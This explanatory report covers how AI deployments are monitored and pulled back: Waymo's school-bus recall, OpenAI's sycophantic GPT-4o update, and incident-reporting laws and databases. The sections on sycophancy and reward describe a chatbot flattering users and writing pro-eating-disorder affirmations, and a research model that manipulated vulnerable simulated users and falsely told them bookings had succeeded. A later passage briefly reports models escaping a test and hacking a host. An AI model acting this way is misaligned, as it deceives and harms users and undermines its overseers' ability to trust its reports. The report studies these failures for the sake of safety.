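| 1 December | A Waymo passes an Austin bus after the fix is complete |
| 2 December | Waymo decides on a recall |
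| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo passes a bus after a remote worker gives it a wrong answer |
| 23 January | The NTSB opens an investigation |
| 25 March | A Waymo passes another Austin bus |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a review of whether the fix worked |

### From the first event to the recall

The fault came from an existing feature meant to keep Waymo's cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. A car that had stopped for a school bus could then wrongly classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way. The fix made the software prioritize staying stopped over making room for the bus.

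Waymo dates the first known event of this kind to 22 September. Its monitoring detected the event, which led to no citation, but the company linked it to the fault only later. Its engineers found the fault in October while examining a rise in the rate at which its cars passed buses. The federal inquiry began 25 days after the 22 September event, Waymo decided on a fix after 38 days, and every car had the fix after 56. Waymo decided on a recall after 71 days and filed it after 79.

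The district sent its first letter about ten weeks after its first recorded violation. Mailing citations accounts for little of that delay. The district had the evidence, but nobody had counted the citations to Waymo until the Atlanta video. A weekly list of owners with several citations could have revealed the pattern in September.

### Nineteen violations and twelve citations

The district counted every Waymo that passed one of its buses between 19 August and 14 November. Waymo counted only the citations it linked to the fault, all from 25 September onward. Even if all 12 of those came from Austin, at least seven of the district's 19 violations had a different cause or no cause that Waymo had established. The fault cannot explain violations from before the new release. Repairing it would therefore not necessarily prevent violations like these, although Waymo says the update also improved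 its cars' behaviour around school buses in other ways.

Counts for Atlanta also differ. A Reuters story in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), reports six violations there, while Education Week (2026) reports nine since May 2025. Comparing violations before and after a fix is useful only if both counts come from the same source and use the same definition.

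It is also unclear whether Waymo's cars passed stopped buses more often than human drivers did. Waymo received about 0.3% of the district's citations. Its cars were almost three times as likely as the average vehicle to pass a stopped bus if they made up 0.1% of the vehicles that met one, but less than a third as likely if they made up 1%. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked how many times each Waymo had encountered a stopped school bus, which this comparison requires. Waymo has said publicly that its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week, but calculating a rate for Austin requires the number of stopped buses they met there.

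School Transportation News reports that the district has recorded fewer violations since it began working with the camera company BusPatrol, and that its transportation director cites a decrease in repeat offenders. It is unfair to compare Waymo's 19 violations in three months with the record of a driver who doesn't reoffend after one ticket, because a fleet encounters far more buses than one person does. A fleet does have one advantage over human drivers, which is that one good repair can correct every car at once.

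### The request to stop during bus hours

On 20 November, the district asked Waymo to stop its driverless service in Austin from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Four days later, Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) whether it had done so or planned to. Waymo declined the district's request, and Pickford said the company disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk. Waymo considered its fixes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). When it announced the recall, Waymo also said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, as Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports.

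On the day of the request, neither side had good evidence about whether the fix worked. The district pointed to five violations after 5 November, when Waymo had written that software updates were in place. But the last violation happened on 14 November, three days before Waymo finished installing the fix, so some or all of the cars involved may still have had the old software. Only Waymo could look up which version each car had.

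Waymo had run its fully updated fleet for only three days. The district had been recording 1.5 violations a week, so even if the fix did nothing, three days would pass without a violation about half the time. Two full school weeks without one would have been much better evidence, because that would happen only 5% of the time if the fix did nothing. The district's police chief said in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* that on 1 December, a Waymo passed a bus that had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute.

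The overall injury rate does not show how safe Waymo's cars are near school buses. Suppose that over the same distance, human drivers would injure 1,200 pedestrians, 12 of them near stopped school buses, and Waymo's cars would injure 100, 36 of them near stopped school buses. Waymo's cars would then injure one-twelfth as many pedestrians overall, but three times as many near stopped school buses.

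The overall rate is more relevant to the harm a pause could do. If riders switched to human-driven cars for eight hours a day, and Waymo's advantage applied to those hours and streets, the pause might lead to more injuries. This is a reasonable objection to stopping the whole service, but a much weaker one to a narrower restriction, such as routing cars away from streets where a school bus is due to stop.

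Waymo also reported that the fault had caused no collisions. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, none of which had led to a collision. Even if each violation had carried a 12% chance of a collision, there would still have been a 5% chance that none of the 24 led to one. The true risk was probably much lower, because the cars could still detect pedestrians and brake for them, but 24 violations are too few to show how much lower.

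The district's position had weaknesses too. It wanted the pause to last until Waymo could guarantee that its cars would obey the law, but testing cannot provide that guarantee. And since the pause covered the hours when buses carry students, Waymo's cars would have met hardly any stopped buses and produced almost no evidence about the fix. Waymo could have avoided this by putting safety drivers in its cars during those hours to prevent violations and record each intervention.

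### A recall that took no cars off the road

Waymo decided on the recall 15 days after it finished installing the fix. In the United States, a vehicle recall is a manufacturer's formal notice of a safety defect and the free remedy for it, and does not by itself require anyone to stop driving. A company can repair software remotely before it files the notice, as Waymo did. Waymo owned all the affected cars, so it had no other owners to inform.

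ABC7 News' *Waymo issues voluntary recall after recorded issues in Texas* reports that Waymo had said it would not take any robotaxis out of service, but Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) states that the recall removed 3,067 from the road. The recall put the cause and the dates on the public record and gave NHTSA a specific remedy to check.

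Waymo has restricted its cars in other cases. In 2026 it acknowledged that on faster roads they might slow down for standing water and then drive into it. It tightened the weather limits on its service while it worked on a permanent remedy, and every affected car had the interim update by 20 April, according to NHTSA. According to another NHTSA notice, Waymo also restricted freeway driving because its cars might enter closed construction zones. Waymo had no finished repair in either case, but it did have one for school buses, and it kept its cars on the road although nobody could yet know how well that repair worked.

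California's treatment of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, was much harsher. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. On 24 October, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Officials said Cruise had not at first shown them the footage of the dragging, but Cruise said it had.

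One event was enough for officials to act against Cruise because the injury was severe and the video showed that the car contributed to it. They did not need a base rate to judge that a car should not drive off with a person underneath. The dispute over the footage also gave them reason to distrust what Cruise said about its safety. In Austin, no child was hurt, and the bus cameras provided evidence that did not depend on Waymo's honesty. The school district also had no authority to suspend a permit, so it could only ask Waymo to stop or seek a legal remedy.

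### Waiting for evidence about the fix

Five of the 24 violations the district had counted by mid-January came after the fix was complete. Schools had been open for about five weeks in that time, excluding holidays, so the old rate would have produced about eight violations. If the rate had not changed, there would be about a one-in-five chance of seeing five or fewer. The fix had not ended the violations, but the count was too small to show whether it had made them less common. Any growth in Waymo's Austin fleet would also have raised the count, even if each car had improved.

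The violation on 12 January had a different cause. A Waymo stopped for the bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The bus cameras recorded the same kind of violation as in the autumn, although this time the car had first stopped and requested help. The count of violations was a good measure of whether children were still at risk, but investigators needed the car's records to find out why.

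In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for four hours of tests with two cars. Such tests can show whether the software recognizes different bus models and their signals, but they are less likely to show what a remote worker will decide about a bus on a busy street.

After each fix, an operator has to start collecting evidence again, because the earlier violations came from software that is no longer in use. Two school weeks without a violation would be good evidence that the rate had fallen from the old 1.5 a week. Equally good evidence of a 90% drop would take 20 such weeks, and Waymo might well update its software again in that time.

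Waymo could have learned more quickly from its own monitoring, which had detected the event on 22 September without a citation. If it had reviewed every encounter between its cars and stopped buses in all its cities, it would not have had to wait for Austin's cameras. During the gradual installation in November, cars with the old and new software were on the road at the same time, so comparing how often each group passed stopped buses would have tested the fix under similar conditions.

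On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, its procedure for checking whether a remedy was adequate. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three quarters of those Waymo owns. According to Claims Journal, most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. The total is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

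Violations did not necessarily become more frequent after the fix. If there had been 20 incidents in the 12 school weeks before it and 30 in the 35 school weeks after it, most would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have almost halved. People were also looking harder for incidents once the investigations had begun. Outsiders cannot calculate how the rate changed without knowing the total number of incidents, their dates and how many stopped buses Waymo's cars met.

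Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* describes a violation on 25 March. Austin's schools were open for roughly 20 weeks between then and the federal query. The district's cameras would have recorded around 20 more violations if they had continued at the rate of about one per school week seen just after the fix. If the cameras were still running and recorded none, Waymo's cars have improved in Austin. But citations for the latest weeks may still be in the mail, and in places without bus cameras a car can pass a bus without getting a citation. The improvement would also have come months after the fix described in the recall, so a later change to the software or to the work of remote staff would be more likely to explain it than that fix.

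## OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The update made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong or at risk. Users had liked the new version in tests, but user ratings can miss harm because people can enjoy an answer that harms them. The cameras on Austin's school buses, by contrast, recorded Waymo's mistakes regardless of what its passengers thought of the ride. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April, and began to restore an earlier version on Monday, 28 April.

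### Signals before and after the release

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that the update validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. One user posed as someone with an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. The table combines their findings with OpenAI's account.

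| Signal | What it showed | What OpenAI did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Emails to executives, March | Users felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had | The chief executive, Sam Altman, asked staff to look into them |
| Offline tests on prepared questions | Good results, but no test measured sycophancy | Counted them in favour of release |
| Expert testers | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off | Released the update anyway |
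| Live comparison with a small group of users, including thumbs-up ratings | Users preferred the new version and were more likely to return daily | Gave this the most weight |
| Usage and public complaints after release | Users objected to absurd flattery | Changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began the rollback on Monday |

The two accounts differ on how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI overruled a specific warning about sycophancy rather than a vague unease.

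In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post, Willison (2025) calls this the company's biggest miss. Testers probably feel uneasy about some updates that turn out to be fine, so a company can't block every update that worries them. But OpenAI could have asked the testers for examples and run the same prompts through the old and new versions. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

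The live comparison could not show whether the replies were good for the people who liked them. It may still have measured users' preferences accurately. The complaints after release came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have been typical.

### How ratings entered the training

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

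A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. Careful reviewers would give an honest reply 0.8 for quality, and 60% of users would give it a thumbs-up. A flattering reply would get 0.6 for quality and a thumbs-up from 90% of users. If ratings have weight $w$, the reward is

$$\text{reward} = (1-w) \times \text{quality} + w \times \text{approval}.$$

With a weight of 0.3, the honest reply scores 0.74 and the flattering one 0.69. With a weight of 0.5, the scores are 0.70 and 0.75, so the training favours flattery. The preference switches at a weight of 0.4. As flattering replies replace honest ones, quality falls but the approval rate rises from 60% towards 90%, so an operator who monitored approval would see a large improvement.

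Once user ratings became part of the reward, a rise in approval was much weaker evidence that replies had improved, because training pushed approval up by whatever means worked, including flattery. The live comparison was not an independent check either, since it also measured what users liked. To monitor such a model, an operator needs a measure that is not used in training and that flattery does not raise, such as clinicians' judgements of randomly chosen conversations.

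*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found the same problem in real conversations. Exchanges with a moderate or severe potential to disempower users, for instance by distorting their beliefs or replacing their own judgement, received a higher proportion of thumbs-up ratings than exchanges in general.

Average ratings can also improve while a model harms a small group of users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on ratings from simulated users. Some of these users wanted encouragement for drug use, theft or violence, and the model learned to give it. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such replies, the model learned to recognize those users from hints in their background and behaved normally with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no substantial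 change. Real users are more varied than these simulated ones.

### Harms that build up over weeks

The flattery was easy to notice because it appeared in ordinary conversations, and ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users could compare its replies in public. One user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT said it had potential.

A delusion can grow without any single reply looking alarming. Suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance that they have made a great discovery, and assumes the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with them if the discovery is real. After five agreeing replies, the user's confidence is 78%, and after ten it is 99%. If the chatbot would have agreed either way, its replies are not evidence and the user should have stayed at 10%. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical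 model to show that even an ideally rational user is at risk of this kind of spiral. The result establishes a possible mechanism but does not show how often it affects real people.

The rollback could not end harms of this kind, because the late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Altman wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. OpenAI kept the March version because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier ones. Comparing the March and April versions would not have revealed the sycophancy they shared.

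### What later evidence shows

OpenAI published its first estimates of users in distress six months after the rollback. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Among 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two, with some overlap.

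These figures do not show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many of the people counted would have been ill without it, just as many rofecoxib users who had heart attacks would have had them without the drug. The estimates also cover conversations from after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025. In the spring, OpenAI was searching conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations but not for distress, so it had no earlier figure for comparison. If it still has a sample of conversations from before and after each update, it could search them now with the same method.

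Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month and found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more. Either way, OpenAI could not safely treat a rise in daily use as a sign that users were doing well.

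*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations from people who said a chatbot had harmed them. Many of them believed that the chatbot was conscious or had superhuman abilities. Because the researchers studied only people who reported harm, their work cannot measure how common delusional spirals are.

No court has yet decided the allegations in the lawsuits. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. Raine had begun discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March, so the April update cannot explain how those conversations began. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and says that it directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

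Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* reports that California has since combined lawsuits over GPT-4o into one proceeding in San Francisco. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counts 33 coordinated cases. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed separate suits on 14 October 2026. Combining the cases does not determine fault, and OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgement while the facts emerge in court.

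### Whether complaints could have revealed the slow harms

A trigger based on the number of complaints would almost certainly have missed any users whose psychosis or mania ChatGPT worsened. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* reports that the US Federal Trade Commission received 93 complaints about ChatGPT in a year, including ones about subscriptions and scams. If ChatGPT had worsened the condition of only 1% of the 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, that would be 5,600 people, about 60 times the number of complaints on all subjects.

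People may not complain while they believe what the chatbot tells them. In March 2025, a mother in Utah complained that ChatGPT was advising her delusional son not to take his medication. She could not find a phone number for OpenAI. Gizmodo could not verify the complaints, but several that it published concern events before the April update, so any pre-update baseline already included such cases.

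The emails to OpenAI's executives in March were an earlier clue, but a count of complaints would have left them out because they described wonderful conversations. Several strangers were writing to the company's chief executive about cosmic revelations, which was unusual enough to justify an investigation, even if not a rollback.

Public discussion would have suggested mainly a less serious problem. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that many users considered ChatGPT's sycophancy irritating rather than harmful. About 1.4% of the discussion concerned addiction, and about 0.26% of users worried about inflated self-importance or a distorted view of themselves.

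Active surveillance would have had a better chance of detecting an increase in psychosis or mania. Suppose OpenAI gives 100,000 users the old version and 100,000 the new one, and searches both groups' conversations for signs of either condition. At a weekly rate of 0.07%, it would expect 70 cases in a week with the old version. If the new version raised the rate by half, it would expect 105. The difference is about three standard deviations, so OpenAI would have a reasonable chance of detecting it. But people would have to use the same version for long enough to be affected. The search would also flag some healthy users. If half of the 70 cases were false alarms, OpenAI would need about four times as many users to detect the same relative increase in real cases.

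### Announced changes and pressure to bring GPT-4o back

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when live comparisons look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. The promise to block launches addresses the April decision. Early trials may help less, because volunteers who enjoy flattery could approve the same fault.

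In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests. In its automated tests, 92% of the updated GPT-5 model's replies in difficult mental health conversations were rated acceptable, up from 27% for the previous version. Clinicians found a smaller improvement, with 39% fewer undesired replies than from GPT-4o, though the two results are not directly comparable because they involve different older models. OpenAI uses the same written guidelines to teach the model and to track its performance, so the automated score has some of the weakness of a thumbs-up rating and is a less independent check than the clinicians' judgements.

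User preference may not show whether a safety measure works, either. OpenAI later tested safety summaries, which help ChatGPT recognize risks that become clear only over time. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies generated with and without them.

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users objected. Some found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers, who said they liked its warmth and needed time to move their work. It removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026). Before the removal, the #keep4o movement called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026).

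These objections are hard to interpret because they may come from people who depend on the model in an unhealthy way or from people who are losing something valuable, and some people may be in both groups. A pull-back that reduces emotional dependence can therefore cause a surge of complaints. It can also hurt the business. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and a memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

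### Actions that a rollback does not undo

GPT-4o in ChatGPT was a chat model, so restoring an earlier version changed the replies all users got from then on, but could not undo what they had already done on its advice. Rolling back an agent also leaves in place any purchases, payments or file deletions the agent itself has made. If the operator of the shopping agent in the earlier calculations had withdrawn the faulty update after three days, the agent would still have made 60 extra bad purchases.

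Williams and colleagues also trained a model to book tickets for simulated users, who could not see that the booking tool had failed. The users gave bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. A real traveller might give that message a thumbs-up and discover at the airport that they had no ticket. Restoring an earlier version would prevent new false confirmations, but the operator would still have to find and help every affected traveller. It could find them by comparing the agent's messages with the booking tool's error log. Running this comparison after every booking would reveal the fault within minutes, without waiting for anyone to complain.

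## Incident reports about AI systems

Users who noticed ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 complained on social media, and OpenAI reacted within days. AI in general has no reporting system like VAERS, where patients can report suspected vaccine reactions. It has long-standing rules for medical devices, a few new laws for the systems legislators worry about most, and two databases built mainly from news stories. The vast majority of AI systems in use fall outside any reporting framework, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026).

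### Databases built from news stories

Volunteers send the AI Incident Database news articles, legal filings and social media posts about alleged harms or near misses involving AI, and human editors decide which describe a distinct incident. By mid-2026 the database held 1,460 incidents from 5,866 submissions. 123 named contributors had sent 84% of those submissions, mostly after coming across an article by chance. If the busiest contributors lost interest, the number of new incidents could fall even if AI were causing more harm.

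The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger and more automated database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. A news service supplies groups of articles about AI-related events, and language models classify each event as an incident, a hazard that could plausibly lead to an incident, or irrelevant. The monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards by mid-2026. It groups articles only if they appear within about four days of each other, so a death, the family's lawsuit and the settlement may count as three incidents.

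A harm has to pass six stages to enter either database. Somebody must detect it, recognize that AI was involved, record it and pass the record on. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident. If 70% of cases pass each stage, 12% of harms end up in the database. If 80% pass each stage, 26% do, so recorded incidents more than double without any change in harm.

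Sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking victims are the most likely to be reported, especially when AI is plainly responsible, as when a driverless car is filmed passing a school bus. Mengesha and colleagues contrast such cases with a credit-scoring model that penalizes people in certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. The lender may replace the model before anyone notices the pattern.

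News coverage can also come too late to influence a pull-back. The AI Incident Database includes a December 2016 article about Michigan's false fraud findings, published 16 months after the state stopped issuing fraud findings automatically.

### Who has to report by law

| Rule | Who must report | Main deadlines | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA medical device rules | Manufacturers and hospitals | 30 days for most manufacturers' reports, 5 working days for the most urgent | Individual reports |
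| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The law requires no publication |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Anonymized annual summaries from 2027 |

The FDA's rules come closest to drug-safety reporting. They apply to AI software that counts as a medical device, such as a program that looks for tumours in scans. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries within ten working days. But if the program misses a tumour, doctors may not find it until months later, and may then blame the radiologist who read the scan. The reporting deadlines do not shorten this delay, because they start only when the manufacturer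 or hospital learns of a reportable event.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Such incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A company may send an incomplete report first and add details later. It must also investigate the incident, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. A company that rolls back a faulty version should therefore keep a copy of it.

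Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it has little practical effect yet because the EU has postponed the rules that define high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies those rules from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then will generally stay exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will usually report to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents.

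California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists three kinds of incident that developers must report: death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model, death or injury from loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. An analysis from the California State Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Goodwin (2025) adds a fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

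These definitions leave out some alarming events. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law, SB 53, did not cover the hack. OpenAI had opposed the law but then asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

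A report under California's SB 53 must give the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. It does not have to include how much the model was used, so the state cannot calculate the rate of incidents per use from the reports. The public will see even less detail, because from 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymized, combined information once a year, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

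The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which experts prepared for the governor in 2025, recommends in its chapter on adverse-event reporting that mandatory reports from developers be combined with voluntary ones from users. The state has partly followed this advice, because members of the public can also file confidential reports through the portal on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. In *Trust but Verify*, a review published a year after the law passed, Ziosi (2026) argues that California still needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have since passed laws with similar duties (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

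Few of the AI failures in the earlier cases would clearly have triggered a report under Article 73 or SB 53. A shopping agent that buys the wrong shirt is not a high-risk system and does not cause catastrophic harm. Article 73 does not cover cars, which the EU regulates separately, and Waymo's school-bus violations injured nobody. A European version of Michigan's fraud system would probably count as high-risk, because the Act covers systems that decide on public benefits. Even then, the 15-day reporting period would begin only once the provider or the agency using the system became aware of a serious incident.

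### Separating harm from exposure

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to learn more from existing public data. An analyst first specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure in two periods, using official figures where possible and otherwise combining partial sources or asking experts. If the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate. Finally, the analyst compares the growth of harm with the growth of exposure and places the system in one of four categories, unless the evidence is too weak.

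| Category | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or flat | Rising | Investigate urgently and consider regulation |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or flat | Keep monitoring in case safeguards fail |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or flat | Protect the people still exposed |
| Receding | Falling or flat | Falling | Continue existing measures |

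Suppose a shopping agent's purchases rise from 10,000 to 30,000 a day while its bad purchases rise from 20 to 40. Complaints double, but the error rate falls from 0.2% to 0.13%, so the trend is mitigating. The agent is more reliable but harms twice as many shoppers, and an operator deciding whether to pull it back needs to know both facts.

The main worked example by Mengesha and colleagues estimates the number of conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. They used a language model to find matching entries in the AI Incident Database and estimate how many harms each entry described. They also searched the OECD monitor, and then made their own estimate from other sources. The table shows how much the apparent trend depends on the method.

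| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Estimated harms in those entries | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | 5,000 to 55,000 times |
| Entries in that database about individual people | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | About 10 times |
| Distinct individual cases in the OECD monitor | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
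| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |

Of the 12 entries for 2025, six concerned individual people and three described safety tests. The other three each combined many cases, and two of them produced almost the entire jump in estimated harms. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. Neither entry shows that chatbots became thousands of times more dangerous in 2025. OpenAI had not published such figures for 2024, so the database had no comparable entry for that year. A company that publishes an estimate of harm can therefore look far worse in such a count than one that keeps its figures secret.

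For their own estimate, Mengesha and colleagues started with the number of weekly ChatGPT users, scaled it up to all chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic, and assumed that 18% of users were American. They then applied OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, which gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. To estimate how many went badly, they used OpenAI's tests of its models on difficult conversations and assumed that 60% of replies were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

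Harm grew by a factor of 1.7 while exposure tripled, which puts the trend in the mitigating category. The share of relevant conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%. The paper's calculated probabilities are 59% for mitigating, 10% for escalating and 32% for no clear classification.

This estimate is far more informative than the raw counts, but it relies on OpenAI's figures for both the number of relevant conversations and the quality of the replies. The tests used challenging conversations, so the share of bad replies in ordinary use may have been much lower. The estimate also assumes that the 0.15% figure applied throughout both years and to every company's chatbot. If distressed people were turning to chatbots more often over that period, exposure grew faster than estimated.

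Annual totals also don't show when changes occurred. Under these assumptions, replies did not improve in the first seven months of 2025, while the number of users kept growing. Anyone monitoring harm then would have seen it rise along with exposure. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the method also cannot detect a problem that appears and disappears within one period. OpenAI released and withdrew its sycophantic update within days, so a comparison of 2024 with 2025 could not isolate its effect.

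### Reports from the people affected

Databases of news reports are usually too broad to reveal a fault in one system. For instance, one entry describes police in New Orleans using banned facial-recognition software, but not how often the software misidentifies people. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting reports about one AI system from the people it affects. The developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body could run the scheme.

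In this scheme, people report specific experiences, the administrator looks for patterns across the reports, and certain patterns trigger action. Reports might show that a medical note-taking tool often makes errors with medicines that patients take on a schedule. The hospital could then warn its doctors and tell the developer. Reports that a new ChatGPT model is dangerously sycophantic could lead to a rollback. Neither news database has such a trigger. According to the paper, no public scheme of this kind is known to be in mainstream use for AI.

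People already report some incidents informally on social media, but it favours problems that make entertaining posts over dull faults that affect few people. ChatGPT's praise for absurd ideas spread easily because anyone could reproduce it. Posts can still provide early clues. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis of the ChatGPT forum on Reddit, which found that posts about using the chatbot for therapy, companionship or emotional support grew substantially after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. An observer could have detected this growth almost in real time, but not how many users it involved or whether GPT-4o caused it.

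A dedicated scheme would still have the weaknesses of voluntary reporting. People would not report harms they do not recognize. And if one group of loan applicants complains more than another, only a review of randomly chosen decisions from both groups can show whether the bank's program treats that group worse or its members complain more readily.

### How far the comparison with medicine holds

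A drug usually keeps the same formula for years, so reports about it accumulate, but an AI system may change every week. Suppose the operator of the shopping agent replaces it weekly, and one version has the doubled error rate from the earlier calculations. Shoppers will eventually file about 70 reports about that week's purchases, compared with 35 for a normal version. But with a median delay of 30 days, only about five of the 70 will arrive before the next version replaces it. A normal version would draw about three by then, so the operator could not tell the two apart. By the time enough reports arrive to reveal the fault, the faulty version will be gone, and the operator will have to find out whether its successors have the same fault.

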